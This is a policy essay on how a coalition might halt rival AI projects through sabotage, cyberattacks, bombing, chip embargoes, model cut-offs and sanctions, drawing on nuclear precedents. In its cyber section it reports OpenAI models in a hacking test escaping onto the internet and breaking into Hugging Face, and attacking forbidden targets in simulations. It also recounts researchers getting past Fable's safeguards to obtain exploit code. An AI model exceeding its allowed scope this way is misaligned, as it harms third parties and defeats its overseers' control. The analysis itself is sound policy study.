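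How much the coalition can learn about Chinese AI also depends on whether Chinese companies keep releasing their models openly. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, but American intelligence can partly make up for this by studying their open models, which anyone can download and test. If Chinese companies came to expect sabotage whenever a release looked too impressive, they would have a good reason to stop publishing them.

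## Could it stop them with cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes?

Most of the evidence about stopping a forbidden AI project by force comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, and there isn't much of it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys the countries that bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and calls such attacks relatively rare.

If attacks only delay a project, the coalition has to keep attacking. Suppose each successful attack delays an outsider by six months, and the coalition wants to hold it back for ten years. The coalition then needs 20 successes in a row. If each attack has a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all 20 work is about 12 per cent, and a single failure may give the outsider time to finish. The outsider also learns from each attack, which may make the next one harder.

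### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (December 2010) inferred the damage from quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges by November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By February 2010 it had disconnected about 1,000 of them. Iran's president admitted only to problems with "a limited number".

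The attackers may not have wanted to destroy the whole plant. The Institute for Science and International Security thought that if the attackers meant to break some centrifuges, slow Iran down and stay hard to detect, they might have succeeded "at least for a while". Ralph Langner, a German security expert who studied the code, suggests in *To kill a centrifuge* that their aims changed. He reasons that between 2008 and 2009 they realised they were running the first field experiment with software as a physical weapon, and that this may explain why they became less careful about secrecy.

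Estimates of the delay vary widely. In February 2011 the institute called the effect significant because the attack had held up the plant's expected expansion and used up scarce replacement centrifuges, Dawn reported. Iran also shut down many groups of centrifuges for months. But the same analysis, quoted in Iran Times' *Stuxnet hit ‘significant’*, found that the attack did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated a setback of 18 months to two years. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of damage inconclusive and thought the attack might have benefited Tehran on balance.

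Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. An attack can delay a plant's expansion without reducing what the plant already produces. A coalition might likewise delay an outsider's next data centre by a year while the outsider kept training a forbidden model in its existing one.

Iran recovered, and by the time it accepted limits on its programme in November 2013, it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice the 2009 peak. Saboteurs struck Natanz again in 2021. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes conflicting accounts of the damage and of how quickly Iran could recover. David Albright, the institute's president, believed the saboteurs wanted to destroy centrifuges and not just cut the electricity, since power is easy to restore. Similarly, a data centre could be running again fairly soon after losing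 its power supply, but it would have to replace any chips it lost.

Stuxnet worked best while the Iranians did not know why their machines were breaking. Sabotage of an AI project might also stay hidden, because large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. But AI developers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually return to the last good copy and lose only days or weeks of work. To cause a long delay, the coalition would have to spoil the work repeatedly without making the developers suspicious, or destroy equipment they couldn't easily replace.

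### The bombing of Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Some people consider the raid a complete success. The international politics blog Duck of Minerva quotes a claim that it halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions forever.

The political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that the raid on the Osiraq reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, he argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a weapon, that inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt, and that the attack may have made Saddam more determined.

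Iraqi sources that became available later suggest that the raid had mixed results. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* argues that it triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and harder technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years after the raid Iraq was almost able to make a nuclear weapon. It got no further because it lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors.

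Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. North Korea had helped build it, so Syria may have lacked the expertise to replace it alone, and civil war broke out four years later. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks may halt a programme temporarily, but that a state with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts. It adds that an attack can drive the work underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. A country that rents its chips and hires foreign engineers might likewise give up AI development after one strike. China has its own researchers and chip industry, so it is much more likely to rebuild.

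### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign in June 2025. One site, Fordow, was under a mountain, and only the United States had conventional bombs with a good chance of reaching it. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants whose locations the attackers knew.

Within days, officials disagreed about how much time the strikes had gained. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months. Some of these estimates may be compatible, because restarting a few centrifuges takes much less time than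 rebuilding an industry.

Nobody outside Iran has been able to settle the question. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities by November 2026. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

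The IAEA also cannot establish the present size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, and its last estimate dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's yardstick if Iran enriched it further.

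The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign. The new war may have set Iran's nuclear programme back further, but there is no reliable public measure of how far because there are no inspectors at the bombed sites. The war did not end the dispute. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that in November Iran was raising the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, roughly the level used in weapons.

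A coalition that bombed data centres could have the same problem. It would see the ruined buildings from space, but it might not know how many chips the outsider had moved beforehand. Each strike would also achieve less if the outsider learned to spread out and bury its equipment. Suppose the first strike delays the outsider by six months, and each later strike causes a delay 20 per cent shorter than the one before. The total delay would then be less than 30 months, however many times the coalition attacked.

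### Faster targeting and the Minab school

AI can help an air force choose targets much faster. In the 2026 war, the American military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

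Whatever caused the error at Minab, faster targeting makes bad intelligence more dangerous. If 1 per cent of the entries in a target list are wrong, an air force that strikes 20 targets a day makes a mistake about every five days. At 1,000 targets a day, it makes ten a day, and its staff have much less time to notice that a building's use has changed since the last check.

A coalition policing AI would rarely need to strike 1,000 targets in a day. Data centres don't move, so the coalition could spend weeks confirming what was inside one. It would have more reason to hurry if it thought a model was almost finished or the owner was about to send copies elsewhere. Mistakenly striking a government that had obeyed the rules would weaken deterrence.

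### How good is AI at breaking into networks?

Cyberattacks could spare lives and might let the coalition deny responsibility, but they have seldom had lasting strategic effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons: attackers could not predict the results with confidence, secrecy rules made operations cumbersome, and few organisations could assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI to help mainly by easing the shortage of experts, which would be valuable to a coalition trying to hold back many projects at once.

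AI has quickly become better at hacking. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic restricted, succeeded at 73 per cent of them. A newer version of Mythos also finished the institute's 32-step simulated break-in on 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the previous version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, on 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute notes that both simulations used small, undefended networks and started with the attacker already inside.

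AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test that the institute built next. Security specialists had reviewed the design of this simulated company network, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A fairly small lead can therefore make the difference between never getting into a network and getting in nearly every time.

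The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. This makes the result a poor guide to what the public can do with the models, but a coalition would switch off the safeguards too. The more important limits are that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

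The companies also consider the skill serious. In February, OpenAI judged GPT-5.3-Codex to be its first model to reach its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. Just Security (2026) explains that such a model could either develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand flaws in networks that people had believed highly secure. Anthropic still restricts its strongest hacking tools. In November it released one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5.2 for approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations.

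Governments are already using this skill in operations. Goldstein cites a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working on offensive operations at the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying agency. He presumes the targets were China and Iran.

The coalition might have trouble limiting such an operation, because an AI sent to disable one data centre might damage a hospital or a bank on the way. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that in July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to reach the goal of the test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

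Jim Mitre of RAND has raised the possibility of a much larger attack, a "splendid first cyber strike" that would disable a rival's ability to respond in kind. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he asked what Washington would do if a laboratory could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button. The tests so far provide little evidence of whether that many programmers could carry out such a strike, because breaking into one unguarded company network is much easier than disabling a country's military networks all at once. The attacker would also have to know that it had missed nothing important.

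RAND has also run exercises on how Washington might react to sudden advances in AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an acute crisis for American security. In a scenario with two competing AI projects, the players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action. RAND published another exercise, about a "cyber surprise", in March 2026.

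In this series of exercises, the United States has to deal with the crisis. If a coalition used its lead to attack Chinese AI projects, officials in Beijing would have to deal with the surprise. Some of them might reason as the aggressive players did and want to act before the next attack. But the exercises are weak evidence of what China would decide, because they were about American choices and Chinese leaders would have different information and options.

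### Does finding flaws help attackers or defenders?

A coalition that is best at finding software flaws has to choose between reporting them and keeping them secret for use in attacks. Its own banks and hospitals use much of the same software as outsiders, so keeping a flaw secret leaves its own networks vulnerable to anybody else who finds it. But if the coalition reports the flaw, the software's makers can repair it for everyone, including the target.

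Other people are now finding software flaws quickly. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most large AI clusters, fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Suppose a coalition knows of ten secret flaws, each of which would let it into a certain data centre, and each flaw has a 20 per cent chance of being fixed every month. After six months, the chance that at least one still works is about 95 per cent. If AI doubles the monthly chance of a fix to 40 per cent, the chance that one still works falls to 38 per cent. The coalition can keep looking for new flaws, but the outsider can also search its own systems, using open models that are about half a year behind the most advanced ones.

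Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Attackers face mostly technical problems, while defenders must also persuade people to accept changes, and an automated repair that breaks a payment system can be as disruptive as an attack. Caleb Withers, a researcher quoted in War on the Rocks, says AI may improve faster at exploiting flaws, where success is obvious, than at messier tasks.

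Real attacks have so far mostly exploited poor security. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This helps criminals who can choose the least protected of a thousand companies, but a coalition has to get into one particular project, whose owner may expect an attack and may have disconnected the important machines from the internet. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has become too good for the simpler tests and that evaluators now need to test it against active defenders. Until evaluators publish such tests, it is hard to say how a leading model would do against a well-guarded laboratory.

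Attackers probably gain more from AI at first, while thousands of old flaws remain open, but defenders may gain more later if they repair those flaws faster than developers write new ones. Cyberattacks would then be better suited to a sudden, early attack than to decades of policing. The attackers' early advantage would also leave the coalition exposed, since it has far more ordinary networks to protect than a hidden project does. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China could wreak havoc in American networks during a conflict, and that the United States lacks both the defences to stop this and a credible deterrent.

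### What survives an attack on an AI project?

An enrichment plant and a large data centre are similar targets. Both are expensive, need a lot of specialised equipment and are hard to replace if foreign suppliers refuse to help. Destroying either one also destroys its owner's means of producing more.

But a finished AI model is easier to save than uranium because it can be copied. Iran could only move its one stock of highly enriched uranium, while a model's owner can keep copies of the weights in ten cities. Sending a one-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes less than 15 minutes. If the owner has even half an hour's warning, or routinely keeps copies elsewhere, bombing the data centre will not destroy the model.

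The value of a strike therefore depends on its timing. A strike before training starts can destroy the chips the project needs. A strike during training can also destroy any work done since the last saved copy. Once the model exists, its owner can run it on a few surviving chips. The sabotage threatened under MAIM would also have to come before a rival succeeds.

A project that still has chips can rebuild quickly. Elon Musk's xAI said it built the first phase of its Colossus data centre, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. If an outsider had that many chips in storage, a strike on its main site might delay it by about four months, or less if it could use an existing building. If it had none, the delay would depend on how soon it could buy, smuggle or make more. Replacing 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost about $3.1 billion, which a large state can afford if anyone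 will sell to it.

Destroying an outsider's chip factories could delay its AI development for much longer than destroying its data centres, because factories take years to build and nobody can copy them or send them over a network. But the same factories may make chips for cars, phones and medical equipment, so the damage would extend far beyond AI. Many of the most advanced factories are in Taiwan, whose cooperation the coalition needs. China, which has nuclear weapons, would probably see the destruction of its factories as an attack on its whole economy.

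Even without new chips, an outsider can recover from a strike by using better methods. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to about 58 per cent of its original amount in six months. If a strike destroyed 40 per cent of an outsider's chips, then about six months later the remaining 60 per cent could match what all the chips could do before the strike, provided the outsider had access to the new methods.

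## How far would control of chips, models and trade go?

A coalition could also deny outsiders AI chips and the machines that make them, cut off access to its best models, or restrict trade more widely. The United States has recently tried all three, so there is better evidence about these measures than about sabotage.

### Who has to agree to a chip embargo?

A chip embargo needs few governments because so few companies can make the most advanced chips.

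| Stage | Leading companies | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with about 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Lithography, which prints the circuits | ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines | Netherlands |
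| Other chipmaking tools and materials | Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials and others | Japan, United States |

That makes five governments. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also names Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's best machines, and argues that export controls on frontier AI will not work without such partners. Six is far fewer members than a treaty needs if nearly every state has to join. But several of the six could each wreck the embargo alone, as the Dutch government would if it let ASML sell its best machines to China.

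The United States can compel some cooperation. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, according to the legal blog Law in Action. TSMC relies on such equipment, so AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places the company within the American sphere of influence. Yet when the United States extended the rule to more chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, evidently because it preferred their consent to a dispute.

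The allies give up a lot of business by restricting sales to China, which accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that only a coalition can match China's scale, and that allied companies need a large enough market outside China to keep investing. The six governments may therefore need other countries as customers even if they don't need them as suppliers.

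American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An embargo meant to last decades would have to survive many such policy changes by six governments.

### What have the controls done to China's compute?

The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since then has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself.

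ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. It puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| How China gets the compute | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
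| Smuggling | 452,000 | 16% |

Without the chips abroad, China would have about 9 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk uses as the world total, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. Without those or the smuggled chips, it would have about half the compute it has now. The controls have left China far behind in compute, and it would be much further behind if the United States and its partners had closed those two routes.

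The controls don't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Chinese companies might therefore have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even without the controls.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, which is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. The figure depends heavily on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade. It also estimates that the annual volume tripled between 2024 and 2025, as chips became more powerful and the rules stricter.

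Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through another company. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

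Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China, which Nvidia had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

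In written testimony, Huang (2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He also said no company could stop smuggling alone. Even if both statements are true, a coalition that leaves enforcement to the seller is relying on a company that loses money whenever it turns away a suspect customer.

Renting is simpler than smuggling, because American rules generally allow Chinese companies to use chips in data centres outside China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, calling such use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand unacceptable. To stop it, the coalition would also need help from those three governments, raising the number of governments it needs from six to nine. It could also make data centre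 owners report their customers. Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones, because the owner can cut off a customer in minutes.

### Could China make its own?

By Epoch AI's median estimate, Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Together they will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of American capacity.

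Huawei's main shortage is memory. Before the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. The restriction therefore takes about two years to have its full effect, and any outsider that sees an embargo coming can prepare in the same way. If Huawei then has only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide that year would cost over $40 billion and raise its output to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

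Restrictions on chipmaking machines take even longer to work but are harder to evade. China has never been able to buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, and Epoch AI doubts that it will have its own before 2030. Chinese factories use older deep-ultraviolet machines, which have to print the finest layers in several passes. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to bar all exports of the more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines too. The Netherlands and Japan make them, so their governments would probably have to agree.

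Huawei's position could improve after 2028. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run.

These numbers would be good enough for a coalition that wanted to stay ahead, but not for one that wanted to stop forbidden projects. In the forecast where Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, it still makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, enough for ten projects with 100,000 each.

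A shortage of compute also delays an outsider less than the size of the shortage suggests. Suppose an outsider has one twenty-fifth of the leader's compute, roughly the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's. At the rates of improvement that Barnett reports, better methods would let it match the leader's current capabilities in just under three years at the slowest rate and less than ten months at the fastest. Chinese models are only about three to seven months behind, probably because their developers also rent chips abroad, concentrate their compute on a few models and distil American ones.

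An embargo would work better against a country with no chip industry, because it could not replace what it lost. An embargo would do little to stop small groups. The chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China are enough for more than 41,000 clusters of sixteen chips each, the size that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

A single government can cut off access to models if the leading developers are all in its country. The United States did this in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of defensive cybersecurity partners.

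Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary. About a day later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world.

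The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including foreign employees of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same period Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

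The order took effect within hours, far faster than any chip control. But it denied foreigners very little of the capability that had worried the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Rasser warns against presuming its claims about its safeguards are correct. Still, a coalition can withhold only capabilities that others don't already have, and those change every few months.

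A coalition could prepare better by checking customers' identities in advance. Outsiders would then get access through front companies and resellers, as Chinese developers allegedly do when they distil American models. The coalition might also need new laws. The Commerce Department relied on export-control rules, but when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Rasser calls the legal ground shaky, and one of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

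Anthropic didn't offer its models in China, so most of the foreigners who lost access were in friendly countries. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, the German Marshall Fund reports, and prominent critics said the decision had weakened the allies' common defence.

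*Dependence Day?* (2026), from the French AI and Digital Council, called the episode another step towards normalising such cut-offs. The customers cut off included the Dutch, Germans, Japanese and South Koreans, whose governments' cooperation Washington needs for the chip embargo. Each time Washington cuts these countries off from a model, it gives them a reason to want some independence from American technology.

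### Sanctions and China's rare earths

Wider sanctions need the most partners, because a country outside the coalition can usually find someone else to trade with. The sanctions that helped bring Iran to accept nuclear limits in 2013 had the support of the United Nations Security Council, including China and Russia, and Europe also embargoed Iranian oil. But North Korea carried out five of its six nuclear tests after the Security Council began imposing sanctions on it in 2006. A coalition can freeze a government's foreign assets in a day, but that government can endure years of hardship if it thinks its survival is at stake.

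Sanctions on China would also hurt the countries that imposed them. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so China would probably suffer more if trade in chips stopped completely. But China has the advantage in other goods. JPMorganChase lists control over critical parts of the hardware supply chain among China's strengths.

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. It used this advantage in April 2025, after President Trump announced large new tariffs, when it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it ran short of magnets.

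In October China announced that exports of five more of the metals would need licences. Copying the American approach, it also claimed authority over some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, and said it would examine uses in advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He met Xi Jinping on 30 October, and China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended for a year a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

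A coalition policing AI should expect the same response, perhaps aimed at whichever member is easiest to frighten. It could prepare by stockpiling the metals and building refineries elsewhere, but that takes a long time. China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and more than a decade later Japan still bought about 60 per cent of its supply from China, down from about 90 per cent.

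### Will other countries find substitutes or become dependent?

Coercion gives China a similar reason to replace what it buys from the coalition. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he is leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that such predictions should be taken seriously. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI chips as the government pushed data centres to buy from them.

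Ending the coercion may not reverse this. In July 2025 Washington again allowed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but Beijing then restricted imports. Epoch AI adds that the shortage of Nvidia chips may improve Huawei's software, because Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips will find faults in the software. Even so, the production forecasts suggest that China would need well over five years to replace American chips in quantity.

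Europe has further to go in AI models. American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, while European laboratories produced only a handful, according to Respublica. Nine days before Washington ordered the June cut-off, the European Commission proposed a package aiming for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services and software over ten years, but it had not settled how to pay for the package. Nolan reports that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

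Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects most countries without frontier AI to become dependent customers. They would bear AI's disruption but get little of the profit. The leader would use its best models to build better ones, and could withhold those from foreigners, making them harder to copy. He fears that even European countries might eventually be unable to refuse American demands for land or military bases. If he is right, a coalition could police many outsiders without military force by threatening to cut off their access to AI.

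A threat to cut off American models works only if a country has no other supplier. The German Marshall Fund reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, and a country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Leicht expects open models to fall further behind as the leaders restrict access. In early December 2026 open models were about three months behind, so for now a country that lost American models would lose a few months of progress.

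Leicht also estimates that independence would cost the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea roughly $500 billion over four years if they built a frontier model together, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. He doubts they will do it. Their finance ministries would have to pay for a project with no clear commercial return, and it would need about 3 million advanced American chips, which Washington could refuse to sell.

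He suggests that the group could try to get the chips by threatening to withhold Dutch lithography machines or South Korean memory. Brazil and Nigeria can't make a comparable threat, so Leicht's forecast of dependence seems more likely to come true for them than for the states that supply the chip industry.

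## Could it coerce states that have nuclear weapons?

Chip controls would probably leave China with enough compute for several large AI projects. A coalition that wanted to shut those projects down would have to threaten something worse than a trade embargo, and China could respond with nuclear weapons. Russia or North Korea could do the same if they hosted forbidden projects.

A state's second-strike capability is its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. It depends on how many of the state's weapons would survive, so a few hidden missiles can deter an attack better than a thousand that an enemy could destroy on the ground. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. The United States divides its arsenal among submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases.

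Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. They explained why in an interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours, released in March 2026. When two states can destroy each other, they think, a dispute depends less on which is stronger than on which is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. Winter-Levy calls this a "balance of nerves".

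The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has had little success in making Russia or North Korea give way on matters they consider vital. Economic growth from AI might not change this, since the hundredfold income gap in Sytsma's simulations is only a tenth of the gap North Korea already faces.

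The coalition could impose far more if AI let it escape retaliation. It could destroy the rival's weapons before they launched, stop the launch order from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles that were launched, though it would probably need to combine all three.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for sound, which the ocean distorts and mixes with the noise of ships. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

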